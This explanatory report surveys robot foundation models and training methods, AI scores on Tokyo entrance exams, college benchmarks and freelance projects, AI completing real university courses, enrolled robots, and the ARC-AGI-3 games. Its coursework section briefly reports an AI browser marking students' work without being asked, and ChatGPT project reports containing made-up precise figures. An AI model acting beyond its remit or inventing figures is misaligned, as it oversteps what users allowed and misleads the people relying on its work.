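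Planning movements in chunks makes the robot slower to react. If salt slides off the spatula in a lump, the arm may keep tilting for half a second or more before it starts a chunk based on the new images. Shorter chunks would reduce this delay but leave less time to calculate the next one.

### Balance and force

On π0.7's robots a simple formula does the rest:

motor force = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × speed

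The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that stops it from overshooting. Engineers choose the constants K₁ and K₂. This method works well for arms on a table or a wheeled base, which cannot easily fall over.

A robot on legs has a harder problem, because lifting a full flask shifts its balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a learned controller for balance, called System 0, added beneath the two layers of the earlier Helix.

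| Layer of Helix 02 | Its job | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and puts actions in order | Not published (7 to 9 in the 2025 Helix) |
| System 1 | Turns camera images, touch and joint positions into targets for every joint | 200 |
| System 0 | Handles balance, contact and coordination of the whole body | 1,000 |

If System 2 still runs at about 8 updates a second, System 1 sets new targets 25 times and System 0 adjusts the motors 125 times between its updates. When the robot picks up the flask, System 0 can begin to correct the robot's posture within a few thousandths of a second, long before System 2 has processed an image of the flask leaving the bench.

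System 0 has 10 million parameters, which is tiny for an AI model. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, in over 200,000 simulated environments that ran in parallel and varied in their physical conditions.

A robot also needs touch to control its force. Helix 02's fingertips can detect a force of about three grams, roughly the weight of a few paperclips, and its palms have cameras to view objects that the hand blocks from the head cameras. Figure has shown the robot pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe, a task similar to topping up a flask, but gives no success rate.

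### What the robot learns from

The most direct training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while it records its sensor readings and movements. Figure used about 500 hours of these recordings for the 2025 Helix. It used a vision-language model to generate the instruction that would have led to each clip. The recordings match the robot's own sensors and movements exactly, but they are expensive. According to Generalist, another robotics company, the recorded movements also tend to be slow and awkward, because operators cannot feel what the robot touches and they see its movements with a delay.

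Recordings of people at work are a cheaper source of training data. Generalist pretrains its models entirely on recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data. Figure reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces after training only on first-person video of people. Such video shows where a hand goes but usually not how hard it presses, and a human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

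Simulation is useful for skills that a robot learns by failing many times, such as staying upright. It is less useful for handling damp salt that clumps on a spatula, because someone would first have to model the clumping accurately.

A robot can learn what words and objects mean from text and pictures on the web. When Figure's engineers asked Helix to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus, although nobody had taught it the connection through robot demonstrations. A robot can learn what a volumetric flask is in the same way, but it needs another source to learn how the glass feels when it starts to slip.

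### Copying people and learning from trials

Most robot policies begin with imitation learning, in which a network trains on recorded demonstrations. Training makes the demonstrated movements more probable, given the images and instruction recorded with them. A well-known weakness of this method is that small errors build up. If the robot holds the beaker slightly lower than any demonstrator did, it sees a scene that the recordings don't cover, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

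A robot that learns by imitation also copies bad habits. To deal with this, Ai and colleagues label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They can then train the model on clumsy attempts and failures, which include situations that perfect demonstrations never reach. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify a quality score of 5 and no mistakes. In tests on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, π0.7 performed worse when the team removed either these labels or the recordings of robots working on their own.

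In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts a task, receives a score, and adjusts its policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Preparing a salt solution would suit this method in one respect, because a balance and a conductivity meter could score every attempt automatically. But each attempt takes several minutes and may break a flask.

One of the clearest measured improvements is in Generalist's GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, which folds a cardboard box in 12.1 seconds. The company's previous model and Physical Intelligence's π0 both took about 34 seconds on identical boxes, so GEN-1 is 2.8 times as fast. Generalist attributes the gain to learning from experience, a new way of running the model, and pretraining on people who work quickly. It does not report how much each contributed, so 2.8 is an upper estimate of the speedup from learning from experience. GEN-1 also became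 faster than the demonstrations it learned from, which would be surprising if it had only copied them.

Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train several versions of π\*0.6, each a specialist in one job, such as folding laundry or making espresso. It then trained a single general model, π0.7, on recordings of the specialists. π0.7 roughly matched their success rates and completed more boxes and mixed laundry per hour than they did. This approach could help a robot learn college-level skills, because engineers could have separate robots practise weighing, pouring and pipetting, then combine the results in one policy.

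### Starting from language

Companies broadly agree on the layers but disagree about what a robot should learn before it learns a particular task. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind start from models trained on language and pictures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model (VLA) as the company's most capable so far, and as more dexterous and reliable than before. This approach is attractive for college work because the robot could read a laboratory handout and would already know the vocabulary.

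*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) makes the main case against this approach. It argues that language-based models can identify what to do but are poor at working out how to do it in space. For example, they fail to untie a shoelace if their robot training included no untying.

π0.7 weakens the objection without removing it. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms that had never done laundry in training, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms. Here the robot body was new for the task, but folding was not, because other robots had supplied examples. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with such broad training data it is hard to say how new any instruction really is. To answer the objection, a language-based model would have to carry out a kind of movement that its training demonstrably left out.

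### Starting from physical experience

Generalist and, more recently, Figure start from data on human activity instead. Figure built Helix 02 from an existing vision-language model. It trained the successor, Helix 2.5, from random starting values on Index, its own collection of recorded human behaviour, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. The argument is that people's actions contain the information about grasping, pushing and recovering that text lacks.

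Both companies have good evidence that this pretraining helps. On Generalist's tasks, policies without it succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 99 per cent for GEN-1, after about an hour of robot data per task. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56 per cent of trials in unfamiliar homes, against 9 per cent for an identical network without pretraining. However, the weaker systems had no pretraining at all, so the results do not show that pretraining on human experience works better than pretraining on language.

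One comparison from Figure comes closer to a fair test. Helix 2.5 reached about the same success rate as a Helix 02 policy while using half as much task data, even though the Helix 02 data came from the rooms used for testing. This is encouraging for the new approach, but the two systems are from different generations and may differ in other ways. A fair test would take two networks of the same size, one starting from language and the other from human behaviour, train them on identical robot data, and compare them on the same jobs. Some of those jobs should depend on written instructions, where the language-based network ought to have an advantage.

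Physical pretraining may also change how people instruct robots. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that Generalist's GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after a person demonstrates it once, for 3 to 12 seconds, with a pair of hand-held grippers. For example, a technician could tap salt off a spatula once and have the robot try. The demonstration does not change the model's parameters. Generalist likens it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so a short demonstration probably wouldn't teach it a completely unfamiliar skill.

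### Predicting what will happen

A robot can also use a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene, to plan in a loop. It predicts the results of many possible movements, chooses the one that would end closest to the goal, carries out the first part of it, and then looks again. When topping up the flask, it might compare tilts of 20, 30 and 40 degrees and reject any that would send the water past the line. In principle, this lets a robot handle situations that no demonstrator recorded.

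Yann LeCun thinks predicting raw video is wasteful for a world model. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) predicts abstract representations instead of pixels, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Meta's V-JEPA 2 follows this design. For the flask, the model would ideally represent the height of the water and ignore reflections in the glass. Google DeepMind's Dreamer models also use a simplified internal summary of the world. The third version outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks without being tuned for each one, and the fourth learned entirely from recordings.

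Other researchers do train models to predict video, because the internet has so much of it to learn from. *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (John, 2026) describes a system by Yilun Du's team at Harvard University that generates a video of an action before the robot carries it out. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, predicts the video and the robot's movements together. It is built on a video generator, and its developers call it a world action model. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that physics is more general than meaning, because objects fall and slide in much the same way whatever they are called. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it offers its Cosmos 3 model as a basis for such systems.

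This approach has been slow because generating video takes a lot of computation. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a world action model with 7 billion parameters, less than half as many as the previous best open model, that runs up to 3.95 times as fast. It also ranked first on RoboLab-120, a public leaderboard hosted by NVIDIA, and a shared test like this is better evidence than tasks a company chooses itself. The start-up Dream Labs says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its world action model can control two-armed robots that were absent from its training data.

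Defenders of world models still have to show that prediction itself causes the improvement, since a model might do well only because its developers trained it on more video. Researchers could test this by training the same network on the same data, with and without prediction, and measuring both success and reaction time. They would also need to check predictions of quantities that are hard to judge from a picture, such as the volume of liquid poured, which can be wrong by 10 millilitres in a generated video that looks natural.

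The two approaches already overlap. A world model generates the pictures that guide π0.7. It began as a 14-billion-parameter image generator, nearly three times the size of the π0.7 policy. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 learned considerably faster with these pictures, because it then has to work out which movement leads from one image to another.

### One network for everything

Some developers want to combine the planner, world model and policy into one model. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) introduces a single network with 19 billion parameters that handles text, images, video and robot actions, all as tokens in one sequence. Reka argues that every handover between separate models takes time, and that each model receives only a narrow request without the full context. In the salt example, a separate policy might receive only an instruction to pour, while a combined model could also take into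 account that the student wanted exactly 0.5 moles per litre and that the last attempt overshot.

Amazon announced FAR-1, a multimodal model for robotics, in December 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that in Amazon's own evaluations, FAR-1 beat several general and specialised models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on certain visual tasks. This suggests that a model designed for robots can perform some visual tasks better than the strongest general models. But these results do not measure movement, so a robot that can locate the line on a flask may still pour past it.

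The best argument against a single network is that large general models are too slow to control a body and small fast ones are not general enough, which is why Figure separated its layers. To overcome this argument, a combined model would have to beat a set of specialised models on complete physical tasks while using the same computing power and reacting as quickly. It would also have to keep its reasoning ability while learning to move, or the robot might pour well but get the amount, 7.3 grams, wrong.

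## Exams and screen-based work at college level

A robot that plans with a language model starts with the model's knowledge, and exams are the usual way to measure it. One of the first serious attempts to get a machine admitted to a university began in Japan, years before today's language models existed.

### The University of Tokyo entrance exam

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot Project to build a program that could win a place at the University of Tokyo, known as Todai. NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) lists two targets for the project, a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own, much harder exam in 2021. Despite its name, the Todai Robot was software. The project's director, Noriko Arai, said in Highlighting Japan's *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016) that the real aim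 was to show the public what AI could and could not do, and how much office work it might take over.

The project built separate systems for mathematics, physics, English and history. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) points out that researchers modified or annotated the questions first in some cases. For world history, the program's best subject, they also supplied by hand several thousand examples of things everyone is expected to know, such as that people cannot cause events after they die. The program scored 76 on one mock paper, 30 points above the average.

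By 2016 the program had scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national test, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). Its standard score was 57.1, on a scale where the average is 50 and about two-thirds of candidates fall between 40 and 60. That was high enough for many Japanese universities but not for the University of Tokyo. The program did better on a written mathematics paper modelled on Tokyo's exam, where its standard score of 76.2 would normally put a candidate in the top 1 per cent.

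In November 2016 the team stopped aiming for the University of Tokyo. The overall result had hardly changed in a year, and Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions requiring "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". Some of the researchers carried on with single subjects. A system from a group led by the telecoms company NTT later scored 185 out of 200 on the 2019 national English paper, as NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports. Without the group's own additions, the score would have been 154. One addition generated practice examples for questions that ask which sentence doesn't belong in a passage, and another looked up pronunciations in a dictionary. Each of these methods solved one type of question, so a new type could have required more engineering.

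General language models passed the exam soon afterwards without this special preparation. LifePrompt, a Tokyo start-up, gave the exam in 2024 to OpenAI's GPT-4, which failed. OpenAI's o1 passed in 2025. In 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, while the best human entrant, on the track for future doctors, scored 453. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that the model also beat the top humanities entrant by 452 to 434. These totals combine the national test with Tokyo's own papers. LifePrompt entered the questions as images, and teachers from Kawai Juku, a large cram school, marked the essays.

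The improvement was greatest in mathematics. In one year, ChatGPT's score on the science mathematics paper rose from 38 out of 120 to full marks, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The earlier model lost marks partly because it explained its reasoning badly.

GPT-5.2 was weakest in world history, scoring 25 per cent. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* says that it had the knowledge but connected it weakly, and that some answers lost marks for exceeding the length limit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80 per cent in the same subject, so the weakness was not common to all language models. World history had been the best subject for the Todai Robot, a far weaker system, but the older program's national test consisted mostly of short answers, while GPT-5.2 had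 to write essays.

A second test makes it unlikely that the models had found the answers online. Nagase, which runs a rival chain of cram schools, tested three models on the exam days, immediately after the papers ended. Its teachers wrote model answers and a marking scheme the same day. In Nagase's *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored above 80 per cent in both science and humanities. A candidate usually needs about 60 per cent to get in.

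The models still had trouble with diagrams. When a question asked for a drawing, Claude did the calculations leading up to it but could not draw it. In Japanese history, the models tended to summarise the documents in the question when they should have used them to discuss the period. GPT-5.2 came first in LifePrompt's science exam but last of the three in Nagase's test, so neither ranking means much. (Nagase used newer versions of the other two models.) More importantly, all three models would have been admitted on the results of either test.

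Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo that people and AI should not compete in this way. He compared the result to a calculator doing sums faster than a person. The comparison suits questions that test memory but is less convincing for the mathematics papers, which contained new problems and required candidates to write out their reasoning.

### From school knowledge to college knowledge

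An entrance exam mostly covers what pupils learn at school. To test college knowledge, AI researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that anyone can give to a new model. Four of them have been especially influential:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law.
- MMMU takes its questions from college exams and textbooks, and includes images such as charts, chemical structures and sheet music.
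- GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology that are hard to answer by searching the web. "Diamond" is its most carefully checked subset.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be as hard as possible for AI.

The recent GPQA score below comes from OpenAI, and both scores for Humanity's Last Exam come from Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that tracks benchmark results.

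| Benchmark | Launched | Best score around launch | More recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | Over 90% (several models) |
| MMMU | 2023 | 56% (GPT-4V) | 84% (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 93% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 9% | 54% (Kimi K2.6, April 2026) |

Companies have since replaced all the models named in the last column, so the best systems of late 2026 probably score higher. The 54 per cent figure is the least certain, because lists like Codesota's may mix models that could search the web with models that could not. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives a firmer figure of 48.4 per cent, which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached by February 2026.

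MMMU offers the closest comparison with students. Ninety college seniors answered its questions in their own subjects and could consult textbooks. The weakest group averaged 76 per cent and the strongest 89, so GPT-5 was within the seniors' range in 2025, across all 30 subjects.

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder than a degree. Experts score around 90 per cent in their own fields, but one sample question asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, which hardly any graduate could attempt. The test also leans heavily towards mathematics, which makes up 41 per cent of it, and the University of Sydney's *AI is failling ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* warns that a high score reveals almost nothing about writing, communication or managing a project. Most of the models tested at its launch gave wrong answers with great confidence, and this finding is more useful for robotics.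 A laboratory robot needs to detect when its answer may be wrong, so that it can ask before it mixes the chemicals.

A model can also score high on a benchmark because it was trained on the questions. MMLU's questions have been on the internet since 2020, and a model trained on them could recall an answer without being able to work it out. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping questions private or by using a new exam, as LifePrompt and Nagase did.

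Benchmarks also leave out most questions that reasonable people would answer differently, because a computer can grade thousands of answers only if each question has one agreed answer. Tokyo's essays allow more freedom, but Nagase's teachers still marked them against a model answer. A student choosing a dissertation topic has no model answer to aim for, and deciding what to investigate is a large part of the work.

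### Getting easy questions right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on one attempt, which can hide unreliability. To measure it, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but not the underlying logic. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts.

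The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter measure, they passed an average of 86 per cent of the families. All five answered every question correctly at least once in four tries, so they were capable of answering them all, but not consistently.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and passed 92.4 per cent of the families. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70 per cent of them (0.978^16), so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions. A robot with the same pattern of errors might count the tubes in a hundred racks correctly and then miscount nearly every rack that had transparent caps. Its owner could not predict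 this from a good average score.

Human raters also made mistakes on these questions, averaging 90.8 per cent on one attempt, below the best models' scores. This average does not measure how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right, so we can't use it to judge whether people are more consistent. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong during development, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

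For a robot, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the questions included an image. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31 per cent of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path, and 23 per cent involved miscounting objects. More reasoning time helped models far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

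Models do better when everyday questions contain only text. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent, and the statement on the SimpleBench website that people outperform every model is now crossed out.

A language model that interprets images poorly can still do well in most written exams, because the question contains nearly everything it needs. A robot has to get that information from its cameras. To prepare a chemical solution, it must see which bottle is nearest, whether the spatula is over the beaker or beside it, and how many flasks are already full. These are judgements of position and number, the two most common sources of error in Humanity's First Exam.

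The models in this test had to work from still images, whereas a robot can move its camera to see a flask from the side, touch the flask, or confirm a weight with a balance instead of judging by eye. But these checks take time, and the robot must first detect that it might be wrong.

### Work that a client would accept

Besides essays and multiple-choice papers, graduates' screen-based work includes drawings, reports, presentations and software that other people will use. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects of this kind, most of them from freelancers who had already sold the work to clients. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. They took people 29 hours on average, although half took less than about 12.

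Each agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer had. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

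In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded in about six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Almost half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 18 per cent had corrupted files. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents did best at tasks such as editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

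Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded in 41.3 per cent of the projects, 16 times the best result from thirteen months earlier. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded in about 21 per cent. Direct comparisons between agents had already shown steady improvement in 2025, when nearly all of their work was still unacceptable. The agents' work on many projects may have been close to the standard for some time before it was good enough.

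Even 41 per cent is far below the marks that older models got in Tokyo. Another test, in the summer of 2026, showed a similar gap. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25 per cent when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

Part of the gap comes from how people score the two kinds of work. An exam gives marks for each correct part, but a client accepts or rejects the whole project, so errors build up as they do in a twenty-step laboratory exercise. An agent that got each of ten essential parts right 90 per cent of the time would average 90 per cent in an exam, but a client would reject about two-thirds of its projects if its errors were independent.

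An exam question tells the candidate what to do and usually has a short answer. In a freelance project, the agent has to work out what the client wants from a brief and a folder of files, keep many pieces consistent, and notice its own mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents failed because they could not check their work, especially when that meant watching a video, walking through a 3D model or playing a game. A person who opened an eight-second video would see that it was too short.

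Weak vision probably contributes to both kinds of failure, but the two tests measure different things. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent of the families in Humanity's First Exam, well below GPT-6.2 Astra, but could still complete two in five freelance projects. An agent with hours to work on a project can sometimes find and fix a mistake that would have lost it a mark in a quick test.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, such as photographing a local building, and jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, such as tutoring. Within screen-based work, though, its standard is higher than an ordinary graduate's. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had done an average of 2,341 hours of paid work on the hiring platform Upwork, and an architect among them would probably have struggled to mix a song or animate a character. A system that can do two-fifths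 of all the index's projects may already have a wider range than any single graduate, even though it still fails at many jobs that a specialist would finish easily.

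## AI in real courses, and whether it learns what is new

Most freelance projects take a person hours or days, but a university course lasts months, and its later work builds on earlier work. Since 2023, several research groups have had a language model do the assessed work of real courses, sometimes without telling the graders.

### Coursework by GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, the University of Reading, in England, set up accounts on its exam system for 33 fictitious psychology students. Two researchers used them to submit 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4, in five modules across all three years of the degree. Students took these exams at home, writing either four short answers in two and a half hours or one essay in eight hours. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the markers, unaware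 of the experiment, flagged only four of the 63 scripts. GPT-4's marks were on average about five percentage points higher than the real students', half the width of a British degree class.

The exception was the third-year module, where GPT-4's essays came towards the bottom of the class. This might mean that it does worse on advanced work, but there were only three essays. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the comparison may not be purely between people and a machine.

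*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covered many more subjects, using 5,579 questions from the exams and assignments of 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The researchers put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways, and its most common answer was right 65.8 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, GPT-4 would have passed the multiple-choice questions in 89 per cent of the courses and the open questions in 77 per cent. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the multiple-choice figure fell to 38 per cent. GPT-4 was weakest at mathematical derivations. The study left out projects and covered at most two-thirds of the required courses in any programme, so it could not show that ChatGPT would earn a degree.

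Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, put ChatGPT through an entire third-year course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. They acted like a student who wants to do as little as possible, pasting the question for each of about 115 pieces of work into the free version of ChatGPT, usually more than once, and copying out the answer. In the runs where ChatGPT did best, they also gave it the relevant lecture notes.

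| Type of work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| **Whole course** | **82.2%** | **85.0%** |

Both totals earn a B. ChatGPT lost most of its marks on three projects that required a working program and a technical report. Its programs did the basic job but often failed when several parts had to work together. Its reports included precise figures it had made up.

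In South Carolina, researchers kept GPT-4 enrolled in an online master's course in health administration for nearly a semester. Derek Newton writes in Forbes that it got very high marks for written work and quizzes, joined the discussion boards and contributed to live online seminars, and that nobody noticed.

### What newer models do

Companies have long since replaced the models in these experiments. In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AI could complete almost all the written work MIT sets its undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*, leaves out "written", an omission that matters for a robot because MIT students also solder circuits and run experiments.

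The other change is that a person no longer has to copy questions into the AI and answers back out. University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes several demonstrations on Canvas, a website that many colleges use to set and collect coursework. In one, OpenAI's agent logged in, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. In another case, an AI browser called Comet reportedly started marking students' work without being asked.

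In February 2026 a 22-year-old entrepreneur, Advait Paliwal, launched an agent called Einstein that he said would do a student's Canvas work unaided. UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) quotes a report from the launch that agents could now complete entire online courses. Einstein went offline the same month after a trademark complaint, and a computer scientist at Tulane University told The Tulane Hullabaloo that he wasn't sure it had ever been real. But students seem to be using other agents this way. IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026) cites an August New York Times report that some Americans were handing whole online courses over to agents. None of these accounts gives an agent's marks for a complete course, so they are better evidence that agents need little help than that they do the work well.

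### Two enrolled robots

Universities have also admitted robots with bodies, though with much less to show for it.

Hanson Robotics built BINA48, a talking robotic head and shoulders, for the Terasem Movement Foundation. It is modelled on Bina Rothblatt, the wife of the foundation's founder, and draws on interviews with her. In autumn 2017 it took a single college course, on the philosophy of love, at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. It joined discussions by video link and debated with cadets from the West Point military academy, and news reports called it the first robot to complete a college course. The foundation programmed and looked after the robot, and the lecturer, William Barry, adapted the class to include it. BINA48 had no arms or legs, so it could not have got to the classroom on its own or picked up a pen.

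Xueba 01, a humanoid about 1.75 metres tall, has a whole body and was developed by the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology with the robotics company DroidUp. In July 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy announced that it had admitted the robot to a four-year doctoral programme in drama and film, where it would study traditional Chinese opera under a professor there. Xueba 01 has therefore met one of the three conditions of Goertzel's robot college student test, which is to enrol. It cannot earn a degree, the second condition, before 2029. The third is to take classes as other students do, so the robot would have to do the reading, rehearsals and written work without its developers' help. The announcement is no evidence of that.

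So neither robot has passed the test. The chatbot in South Carolina came closer to doing a course the way the students did, but only because the course was entirely on a screen.

### Passing without learning

A more basic objection to all these results is that a model can pass a course without learning anything from it. ChatGPT could have taken the Illinois final in the first week of term. When a student gets a B in control systems, an employer can conclude that she learned a difficult subject in four months and could probably learn another. The employer can't conclude this from ChatGPT's B, because the model had learned the subject before the course began.

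The Illinois results allow a rough check on how much the teaching helped. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested ChatGPT with and without the lecture notes, allowing several attempts each time. The notes raised its marks by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the type of work. Either most of the lecture material was already in the model, or the model could not use it.

A second comparison makes the latter explanation more worrying. The written part of the final was mostly midterm problems with small changes, and students already had the midterm solutions. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same solutions, its marks hardly changed, although it was losing more than 13% of the marks on that part. Most students with a worked answer to nearly the same problem would have done better. But this was a 2024 model, and newer ones make far better use of what they read.

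Examiners can measure learning by testing students before and after a course and comparing the scores. A student who goes from 20 to 85 has learned much more than a model that goes from 88 to 89. But a high starting score leaves little room for improvement, so a fairer test of a model's ability to learn would use material that could not have been in its training data.

### Games without instructions

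ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short video games designed for this purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The designers banned letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, so that general knowledge would help little.

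Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, explains that the levels share rules but keep adding new ones, so a player has to remember what worked earlier and apply it later. In this respect a game is like a very short course.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out, the score for each completed level is

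level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

When the games came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Slowness alone doesn't explain this score, because the official runs stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person, and a model that finished every level just before that limit would still have scored about 4 per cent. The models of March 2026 finished almost no levels beyond the easy opening ones.

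The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, which was the requirement for a game to qualify. Using the foundation's records of play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A machine can therefore score well below 100 per cent and still match an ordinary person.

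### How memory changed the scores

In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so poorly at simple games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to the software that connected the model to the game. After every move, this software deleted the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves.

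OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize answered that it used the same plain setup for every company to make comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since published results from both a standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and an adapted setup, in which the model can use any memory features its developer has built.

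| Model (2026) | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Hidden | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to get its perfect score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's figure of 70.3 per cent for the same model with the standard setup.

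In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a shorthand for keeping track of a game. One line of its notes recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

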